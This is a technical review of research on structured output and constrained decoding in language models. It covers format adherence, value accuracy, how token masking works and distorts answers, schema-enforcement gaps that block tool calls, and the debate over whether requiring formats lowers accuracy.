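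More examples don't always help. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on classifying software requirements. Some models did worse once the prompt exceeded a certain number of examples, even relevant ones, and the best number differed between models. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's performance instead dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more, so a developer who tried only two or three would have concluded that examples were harmful.

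Both studies tested classification, so the results may not carry over to JSON objects with many fields. The order of the examples may also matter, because earlier research cited by *CME-SpectrumBench* found that models give more weight to information at the start of a prompt. Developers can test both effects by varying the number and order of their examples and counting the valid answers.

A prompt that improves the format can also make the content worse. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five prompting strategies on 22 models that had to extract data from text. The strategy mattered more than model size. The right strategy made weaker models produce valid structures, but it also increased the number of wrong values. Some of those errors may have come from answers that programs previously could not parse.

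### Less familiar formats and smaller models

How well a model follows a format depends partly on the format. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models, all from early 2025 or before, on 18 formats. Most of the models scored above 90% on JSON. On TOML, a format for configuration files, the six commercial models averaged 76%, while the six open models, all small with no more than 8 billion parameters, averaged 9%. GPT-4o mini scored 30% on TOML but at least 75% on each of the other four text formats, so it could evidently handle similar content in a more familiar format. TOML is probably rarer in training data, although the study didn't measure this.

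Small models can struggle even with JSON. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, had four open models turn questions about program code into JSON search requests, with the schema in the prompt. A model that broke the schema received an error message and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Each model had 60 trials:

| Model | Produced a valid request | Got the right search result | Right results among valid requests |
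|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 35% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53% | 35% | 66% |

When the small models produced a valid request, it was about as likely to be correct as one from a large model. They may have produced valid requests mainly on the easier questions, but the figures still suggest that format errors account for much of the difference between the large and small models.

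Large models can also use the wrong format. When Narasimhan gave Llama 3.3 70B tools to call, it sometimes began a call with `<function=` instead of writing the JSON the hosting service expected, and the service rejected the call. The model had probably learned the `<function=` format in training.

### Differences between runs

A model may also change its format from one run to the next. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, gave six models 75 prompts that included a schema. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of nine temperatures, from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers then scored how consistent the structure and the content were across the ten answers, with 1 as the highest score. Four of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025, show the range:

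| Model | Structure at 0.1 | Structure at 0.9 | Content at 0.1 | Content at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Nova Pro | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept almost the same structure even at high temperatures. Lowering the temperature made Claude 3.5 Haiku's structure more consistent but not Llama's, so a lower temperature doesn't reliably fix format errors.

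The scores are useful for comparing models but hard to interpret on their own. STED, the measure behind them, matches the fields of two JSON objects and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The consistency score then depends on how much these ratings vary:

```
consistency = (1 / (1 + 2d))^20
d = standard deviation of the similarities / largest possible standard deviation
```

Because of the power of 20, a spread of less than 2% of the maximum is enough to halve the score, so a content score of 0.5 doesn't mean half the answers disagreed. The score also doesn't depend on how high the similarities are, so ten answers that all differed from one another by the same amount would score a perfect 1.

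STED also tolerates some changes that would break a program. Wang and colleagues designed it to treat `user_name` and `userName` as nearly the same. When they replaced every key in their test objects with an equivalent name, STED still gave an average similarity of 0.86, although a program looking for the original keys would have found none of them.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

Even when an answer matches the schema, its values may be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the answer with the correct one. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, plus text versions of 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings.

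With the schema in the prompt, every model gave valid JSON that matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but no model got more than 80.4% of the individual values right. The table shows five of the models. Its last column leaves out the meetings, where almost no answer was entirely correct.

| Model | Valid answers | Correct values | Entirely correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
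| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Phi-4 | 96.9% | 78.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". No schema check would catch this error, and a person would have to check the transcript to notice it.

Some of the errors are less serious, because a value scored zero unless it matched the correct answer exactly. "United States" scored zero where the correct answer was "American", and so did a list with the right items in the wrong order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score rises from 79.8% to 86.9%. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

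Accuracy depended heavily on the source text. The best model got 83.0% of the values right for the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% for the scanned documents and 23.7% for the meeting transcripts. The transcripts were long, averaging about 7,300 tokens, and often had several people talking at once.

Newer models have improved only slightly. On Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, which extends the test to 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest value accuracy, 82.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 gives valid answers 99.3% of the time but gets only 78.7% of the values right. Interfaze sells its own model for structured output, which ranks eighth on the leaderboard.

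Singh and colleagues also tested whether it helps to enforce the schema during generation instead of only putting it in the prompt. They tried this with three models on the 115 meetings:

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
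| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcing the schema produced more valid answers from the two Gemini models but about seven fewer from GPT-5.4. The cause of the drop is unclear. Some answers may have been cut off at the 2,048-token limit, since blocking invalid tokens can't prevent an object from being left incomplete. The share of correct values hardly changed for any model, because a schema that requires text for the target age accepts both "25 to 35" and "15 to 35 years", regardless of which is correct.

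## What does constrained decoding guarantee, and when does it block tool calls?

Constrained decoding, the technique behind strict mode, prevents errors such as the invented fields in Ronacher's edit calls or a temperature sent as text. It can't ensure that the temperature is correct, and on some servers it has stopped models from calling tools at all. Both the guarantee and its failures result from how the software blocks invalid tokens.

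### How masking works

Before the model writes anything, the serving software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. It then repeats these steps for each token:

1. It works out which tokens could come next in a valid output.
2. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes that token's probability zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
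4. It draws a token and adds it to the output.

Engineers call the list of allowed and blocked tokens a mask. If p(i) is the model's own probability for token i, the probability after masking is

```
q(i) = p(i) / S    if token i is allowed
q(i) = 0           if token i is blocked
S = sum of p(j) over all allowed tokens j
```

Suppose the model has written `{"celsius": ` and the schema requires a number. Only three tokens have any real chance of coming next:

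| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 50% | No | 0% |
| `4` | 40% | Yes | 80% |
| `5` | 10% | Yes | 20% |

Here S is 0.5, so masking doubles the probability of each digit. The 4 is still four times as likely as the 5, because the mask contains no information about the weather.

Tokens often don't line up with the parts of a schema. The model may write the key `celsius` as `cel` and then `sius`, so the software has to allow any token that could still lead to a valid output. Checking a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens this way at every step would be slow, so libraries such as XGrammar and Outlines do much of this checking in advance. Chavan (2026) timed both in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and barely slowed generation. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds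 on average, and 19.5 seconds for the slowest schema.

Masking requires access to the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that services such as OpenAI's don't give developers this access. Anyone using a hosted model therefore depends on whatever constrained decoding the provider offers.

### Why masking can change the answer

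Constrained decoding allows a token if at least one valid output could follow, even if the model is very unlikely to write that output. This can force the model to finish an answer that it would rarely have written without the constraint.

Suppose a shop's schema has a `status` field with two permitted values, `approved` and `refund_denied`. The model starts the value with `refund` 60% of the time, nearly always to write `refunded`, and otherwise writes `approved`. The software allows `refund` because `refund_denied` begins with it. It then blocks `ed`, which leaves `_denied` as the only way to finish:

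| Value | Model writing freely | With masking | Free answers, invalid ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refunded` | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| `refund_denied` | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| `approved` | 40% | 40% | 98.5% |

The last column keeps the model's relative probabilities among the valid answers, and masking nearly reverses them. Rejection sampling, which generates answers without masking and discards the invalid ones, reproduces the last column exactly. In this example it would discard about three answers in five. With a stricter schema, it might almost never produce a valid one.

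Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, looked for a way to get the same distribution without the waste. In principle, the software only has to weight each token by the chance that it leads to a valid output:

```
q*(i) = p(i) × c(i) / sum of p(j) × c(j) over all tokens j
c(i) = probability that the model, writing freely after token i,
       would finish with a valid output
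```

In the shop example, c is 0.01 for `refund` and 1 for `approved`, so the weights are 0.006 and 0.4, which normalize to the 1.5% and 98.5% in the table. Ordinary masking treats any c above zero as 1.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Mixtral, an open model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only `00000` and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. Mixtral's first digit was 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only `00000`. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a simpler version in which the model assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then come up 1/17 of the time, but masking produces `00000` half of the time.

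Calculating c exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so researchers estimate it. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and makes the paths that lost the most less likely next time. With enough samples it converges on the target distribution, but a program that needs one tool call can't wait for hundreds of samples. Özgü and colleagues found ASAp up to 20 times slower than masking and, on average, further from the target distribution. *AdapTrack* (2025) found it about equal to masking on two of four datasets.

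Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to predict c from the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. The program, trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, brings the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking does and adds at most 25% to the running time. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to suit the grammar, which improved results by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks. These results are promising, but Özgü and colleagues tested database queries and logical formulas, which have much more intricate grammars than a typical tool call.

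For most tool calls the distortion is probably small, because masking changes an output only where the model would otherwise have sampled a blocked token. If a model's unconstrained answers are valid 98% of the time, a mask that blocks only invalid answers can affect at most 2% of them. In the shop example, the developer could fix most of the problem by listing the two permitted values in the prompt. SGLang's documentation page on *structured outputs* advises developers to describe the format in the prompt even when the server enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy that models lose in structured formats to the request for a format, and only a small part to masking.

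### Gaps in the guarantee

A developer may think a server is enforcing a schema when it isn't. vLLM enforces a tool's schema when the request forces a call, either to a named function or to any of the available ones. If the request lets the model decide whether to call a tool, vLLM doesn't constrain the output and only parses it for calls afterwards, so the arguments can be malformed. Even for a forced call, an older version of the vLLM documentation promises only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

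Settings can also weaken the grammar. By default, XGrammar requires an object's fields to appear in the order the schema lists them. According to XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, a developer can turn this off, but the grammar then stops tracking which fields have appeared. If a schema requires `a` and `b`, the model can then write `a` twice and leave out `b`.

Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema standard. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025, the task of extracting data from 35 PDF documents. They used five schemas and ran every extraction twice, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the provider's structured output mode. The table shows how many answers were valid:

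| Documents | Schema in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés (31 fields) | 26 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Company financial reports (369 fields) | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Loan agreements, research papers and sports results | 81 of 126 | 77 of 126 |
| All | 107 of 210 (51%) | 77 of 210 (37%) |

Enforcing the schema lowered the number of valid answers mainly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema. Anthropic rejects schemas that refer to themselves or exceed a certain complexity. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. None of these limits apply when the schema is only text in a prompt.

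On the remaining documents, the totals barely changed, but individual models' results did. With the schema enforced, the two Claude models each produced only five valid answers, all for sports results. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6% to 51%.

The success rate for financial reports was 0%. Each report required about 24,400 tokens of JSON. With the schema in the prompt, 20 of the 42 attempts failed because of a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON doesn't permit but many programs could remove. In another 19, the model returned nothing that a program could parse. Constrained decoding should prevent the stray commas, but the attempts that used it also failed, possibly because the schema exceeded the providers' limits. Ferguson and colleagues suggest studying whether splitting such schemas into smaller parts would help.

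They also suspect that enforcement makes models attend less closely to the document, because GPT-5's share of correct fields on loan agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. But an invalid answer scores zero on every field, and there were only ten agreements, so two invalid answers would have produced almost exactly this drop with no change in the other eight.

Enforcing a schema can also make an answer more likely to be cut off at the token limit. An unconstrained model that is running short of tokens can leave out some fields and close the object. A mask prevents the model from closing the object until it has written every required field, so it may run out of tokens first.

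Constrained decoding software can also have bugs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which presents one such tool, reports that competing tools often crash or produce incorrect output. In *tool_choice*, a Hugging Face post about GLM-5.2, one user reported that forcing a tool call made vLLM crash or hang, apparently because the grammar didn't include one of the model's special tokens. Letting the model choose whether to call a tool worked, and so did naming a particular function.

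### Valid calls with the wrong arguments

Even when constrained decoding works, output that matches the schema can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often this happens with very small models, of the kind that might run on a phone. Three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. In a separate test, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool.

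| Test | Result | Schema in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| | Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| | Invalid | 38.5% | 0% |
| Calendar calls | Valid and correct | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| | Valid but wrong | 8.5% | 52.0% |
| | Invalid | 0% | 0% |

On the short problems, enforcement made almost no difference to the number of answers a program could use, but it made the failures harder to notice. Without enforcement, a program would have rejected 38.5% of the answers and could have tried again or referred the request to a person. Enforcement would have made it accept nearly everything, including the wrong answers. A team that tracked only the rate of valid JSON would have seen it rise from 61.5% to 100% and might have concluded that the system had improved.

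The calendar calls got much worse. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model wrote a valid call with the correct date, time and topic but a length of 180 minutes. A wrong duration was the only error in 102 of the 104 failed calls.

In the calendar test, the model wrote valid calls every time without enforcement, which doesn't fit Ray's explanation that small models have little capacity to spare for formatting. A mask that blocked only invalid calls would have had almost nothing to block, so it couldn't have changed nearly half of the results. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. The grammar may have been stricter than the schema, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing between them. The serving software may also have been at fault, since Ray found that one model's accuracy under the same enforced schema depended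 on whether it ran on vLLM or SGLang. A log of the blocked tokens would help settle the question.

Chavan found that enforcement usually improved the content. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters performed 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a function call. Without enforcement, 79% to 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all of them did. The table shows the average score for correct content:

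| Model | Without enforcement | With XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Many of the original errors were correct values of the wrong type. Two models read the price on a receipt correctly but wrote it as the string `"4.98"`. Once the mask blocked the quotation mark, they wrote the number. Ray's short problems were harder for the models, and a mask can't supply an answer that a model hasn't worked out.

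One of Chavan's tasks required two calls, a web search and then an e-mail. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without enforcement, because the schema accepted a list containing only one call. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls when XGrammar enforced the schema and received full marks, but the body of its e-mail was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Chavan concludes that a correctness gap remains and that it depends on model size. There is good evidence for the gap but very little for the effect of size, because a single task separates the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from the rest. Its entire shortfall of about 0.06 comes from the missing e-mail.

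### When the mask blocks the tool call

A mask can also make a required call impossible. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) noticed this in a working agent that analyses inquiries from foreign buyers. Its instructions required it to search the web for the buyer, look up product standards and then write an analysis. When the researchers enforced a JSON schema for the analysis, the agent stopped searching and wrote the analysis anyway.

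They reproduced the problem with six open models of 20 to 397 billion parameters and with GPT-5.4 mini. The test used one inquiry, about 2,000 reels of LED lights for an American importer, and ran it five times per model in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Open models | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available, no schema enforced | Called a tool in 100% of runs | Called a tool in 100% of runs |
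| Tools available, schema enforced | Called a tool in 0% of runs | Called a tool in 100% of runs |
| No tools, schema enforced | 80% to 100% valid answers | 100% valid answers |

Five runs are too few to measure a rate precisely, since a model that called a tool 40% of the time would make no calls in five runs about 8% of the time. But the open models, one of them on two different servers, made no calls in any of the 35 runs with both settings. More than 200 further requests to one of them, covering other companies and markets, also produced no tool calls.

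The raw output contained no tool calls, so the parser had not lost them. Li and colleagues found the cause by tracing a request through SGLang's code. The server passes the schema for the final answer to XGrammar, which produces a mask for each step, and SGLang applies the mask from the first token. A JSON object has to begin with `{`, but Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with `<`, so the mask blocks it.

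Suppose the model strongly favours a tool call. The third column of figures below shows what would happen if the grammar allowed either a call or the final answer:

| First token | Model's probability | With the answer's mask | With a mask that allows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tag of a tool call | 97% | 0% | 98% |
| `{` | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| `I` | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The answer's mask forces the model to start writing its analysis before it has looked anything up. Li and colleagues write that the mask blocks `<` throughout the answer. This is an overstatement because JSON strings can contain the character, but the model can write it only once it is already filling in a field of the final answer.

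The failures were hard to detect because the outputs matched the schema. GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Some answers included a field indicating that a search was needed, although no search took place.

Li and colleagues tried several remedies before they found the cause, and every one left the rate of tool calls at zero or close to it:

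- **Stronger instructions.** They told the model to use its tools, in both the system prompt and the user's message. This can raise the score of the opening tag, but the mask then replaces that score with minus infinity.
- **Forced tool choice.** They set the server to require a call. The server apparently still applied the mask for the final answer, although the paper doesn't trace this case through the code.
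- **Fine-tuning.** They trained versions of a model on up to 6,000 examples, and another with reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's scores too, so the mask cancels its effect in the same way.
- **Simpler schemas.** They reduced the schema to between one and three fields. Even the smallest JSON object has to begin with a brace.

They also propose that models prioritize matching the schema over taking action when they have to do both. Their experiments don't support this, because the mask would have blocked tool calls whatever the model prioritized. Testing the idea would require describing the schema in the prompt without enforcing it, or using a grammar that allows tool calls. If anything, the answers that mentioned the need for a search suggest that some models would have called the tool if they could.

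The trace covers only SGLang and Qwen's call format. SGLang and vLLM both used XGrammar, so their matching results probably have the same cause, although Li and colleagues take the match as a sign that the server isn't responsible. The other open models also begin their calls with something other than a JSON object, which would explain their results, but nobody has checked whether it does. OpenAI doesn't publish how it enforces schemas, but GPT-5.4 mini's results would make sense if its server allowed tool calls alongside the final answer, or applied the schema only once the model began that answer.

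Separating tool calling from schema enforcement solved the problem. In the first stage, the model can call tools and no schema applies. In the second, the harness adds the results to the prompt, removes the tools and enforces the schema. The share of runs with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per run, and every answer was still valid. This approach requires at least one more generation, and the model has to read the request and the tool results again.

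A better grammar could avoid the extra generation. Li and colleagues recommend that servers support grammars that allow tool calls as well as the final answer, and XGrammar's documentation describes a way to write them. In simplified form, the rules would be:

```
response     = tool_call or final_answer
tool_call    = opening tag, arguments that match the tool's schema, closing tag
final_answer = JSON that matches the answer's schema
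```

This gives the model the choice in the last column of the table above, so it could still skip a required call. For the Boston request, the harness could allow only `tool_call` in the first response and only `final_answer` once the weather data has arrived. The model would then have to call the weather tool before answering, though it could still request the weather for Austin instead of Boston.

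## Does requiring a format make answers worse?

A schema that doesn't affect an agent's tool use may still affect its answers. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 arithmetic problems when it can answer in any form, but only 80 when it has to answer in JSON. The ten-point drop is called the format tax. The request for JSON may have interfered with the model's problem solving, or the mask that enforces the JSON may have led to worse answers. The model may also have solved all 90 but written ten of the answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognize. Researchers have argued about these explanations since 2024, and their estimates of the tax range from less than zero to more than 60 points.

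### The first study and a vendor's reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with formatted ones on five models. Three of the tasks required reasoning: solving school maths problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. Scores on these tasks generally fell as the format rules became stricter, and were usually lowest in JSON mode, a provider setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

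The school maths results for four of the models show how much the loss varied. The last column gives the share of JSON answers that a program couldn't parse.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no set fields | JSON, set fields | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
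| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable answers aren't the main cause of the losses. On the last-letter task, almost all of Llama's JSON was readable, but it scored 38 points lower than in free text. GPT-3.5's results in the table also support their argument. But Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points on a task where 60% of its JSON was unreadable, so broken formatting probably explains nearly all of that loss.

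The order of the fields explains another part of the drop in performance. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it generated its answer before any reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt mainly objects that the prompts were unequal. The free-text prompt described the expected answer in detail, while one of the JSON-mode prompts said only "You must use the tool", without naming a tool or any fields or mentioning JSON.

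Kurt also objects to the scoring, because Claude 3 Haiku extracted the results from the answers. On one set of stored free-text answers, extraction with a simple text pattern based on the prompt's own format gave a score of 35% correct, compared with 57% using Claude and 61% using a more flexible set of patterns. The free-text scores therefore included many answers that a simple pattern would have missed.

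With matched prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better when the software enforced the JSON:

| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's conclusion that structured generation clearly doesn't hurt performance is too strong, because it rests on one model and small gains. The four-point gain on the last-letter task is six questions out of 150, and the enforced pattern required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers. But the rerun is good evidence that poor prompts caused most of Llama's original loss.

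In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, who have no product to sell, report further mistakes in the original study. Some prompts told the model to pick one of "four choices" and then listed seven, and some examples came from a different task.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI setting that enforces a full schema. With this setting, the model scored 91.7% on school maths, compared with 94.6% in free text and 87.2% when the prompt only asked for a format. Enforcing the schema also produced higher scores than asking for a format on the other two tasks, which doesn't fit the study's conclusion that stricter constraints generally do more harm.

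### Is it the request or the enforcement?

To separate these two effects, Lee and colleagues gave models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. They tested six open models and four hosted ones on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format. The effect was already present with the prompt alone in 36 of those, and appeared only under constrained decoding in the other 3.

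| Condition, open models | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

These scores count a correct answer even if its format is broken. That suits a study of reasoning but understates the value of enforcement for a program that needs valid output. If validity and correctness were independent, about 32% of the answers would be both valid and correct without enforcement, and about 51% with it.

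The scoring method affected the measured loss from requiring a format here too. On the competition maths problems, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers and 6.6 when a judge model compared them with the correct answers. About a third of the apparent loss came from correct answers that the program had missed.

Three recent hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano scored about five points lower. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt the three newer models on average either. But when the server enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition maths fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the model for enforced JSON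 and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

Requiring a format can also affect the quality of prose and the variety of answers. In a separate writing test, asking five models for LaTeX lowered the judged quality of their prose by about 5 to 16 points, and removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that answers to open requests such as "Name a tree" became more predictable when models had to give them in a data format. However, only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually.

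### A study that blames the enforcement

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the source of the tax. Three open models each answered 200 school maths problems with five random seeds:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
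| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Two of the models did better when asked for JSON, and all three did worse when the server enforced it. Most of the evidence against enforcement comes from Llama, because Qwen's loss was small and Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss as noisy.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. On competition maths, Lee and colleagues found that asking it for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points, and enforcing the JSON lowered it by another 6.5. On school maths, asking for JSON raised its score by 4.2 points. One likely reason for the difference is that school maths is easier, and a distraction does less harm when a model can solve nine in ten problems.

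Some of the 4.2-point gain with JSON may also come from scoring. The scoring program may have missed correct answers in free text that it would have found in JSON, which puts the answer in a labelled field. In a separate experiment, Verma applied three extraction rules to one stored set of Qwen3-8B's answers to school maths problems, and the score ranged from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on the rule.

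The two studies' results on enforcement are more alike than their conclusions. In both, enforcing a format usually lowered scores by a few points and occasionally by many more. For example, Lee and colleagues found that SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points on competition maths when asked for JSON and 22.8 when the server enforced it. They didn't test Llama-3.1-8B, so their average doesn't include its loss.

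Llama's 25-point drop still needs an explanation. A model that is only asked for JSON can write out its reasoning before the object, but a mask that applies from the first token prevents this. Qwen could hardly have scored 93.9% without writing out any reasoning, so the grammar must have allowed some inside the object. Llama may have written less reasoning there, or put the answer first as GPT-3.5 did. Reading a few dozen of Llama's answers produced under the mask would probably show which happened.

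### Can enforcement be harmless by definition?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same. If Z is the probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at each step on the way to the correct answer, then

```
P(correct, enforced) = P(correct, free) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
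```

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability. Suppose a model has finished its working and would give the right answer in the right format 72% of the time, a wrong answer in the right format 8% of the time, and an answer in the wrong format 20% of the time. If the mask blocks the wrong-format answers at the first token, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.72 / 0.8, or 90%.

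The proof is sound, but it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. That makes sense for a program that can't read such an answer. Lee and colleagues give credit for these answers, so the proof doesn't apply to scores like theirs. The proof also assumes that the reasoning is already complete. If the model has to reason inside the JSON, the mask can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that answers could then get better or worse.

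The paper's experiments fit the proof. Six Qwen models first solved the last-letter problems with no required format, and a second step extracted the answers. Enforcing a pattern in that second step raised accuracy by about three to six points.

### Truncation and long schemas

Some of the largest reported losses come from answers that ran out of space. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested models on 100 of the hardest problems in a standard competition maths set. Before the final answer, the 1,774-character JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list possible pitfalls, check each step and describe another way to solve it. A control prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

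| Model | Free answer | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's loss of 36 points looks like strong evidence that JSON damages reasoning. But the limit was 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached it. Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

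| Token limit | JSON answers cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Truncation therefore accounts for about 31 of the 36 points. With enough space, Haiku scored higher in JSON than it had in detailed prose under the original limit, so there is little sign that JSON itself made its reasoning worse.

In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B solved only 27.2% of the school maths problems in free text, because its thinking mode was on and the long reasoning hit the token limit. This produced an apparent format effect of 27 points, which disappeared with thinking off.

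GPT-4o-mini's loss must have another cause, since none of its answers were cut off and a higher limit barely helped. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning, because a model close to the limit of its ability has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field names while it solves the problem. The results only partly support this. With a schema of just two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, almost the same as its 59.0% in free text, so JSON syntax alone evidently lowered its score very little.

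The long schema also determines how the model divides up the problem, and the same instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by nearly nine points even in prose. Fan acknowledges that the schemas differ in length, number of fields and nesting, so the experiment can't show which of these differences lowers scores.

The claim that stronger models are unaffected is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan blames the drop on a change in the provider's servers. Even if that is right, a change that affected only the long schema would mean Sonnet's resistance to long schemas isn't dependable.

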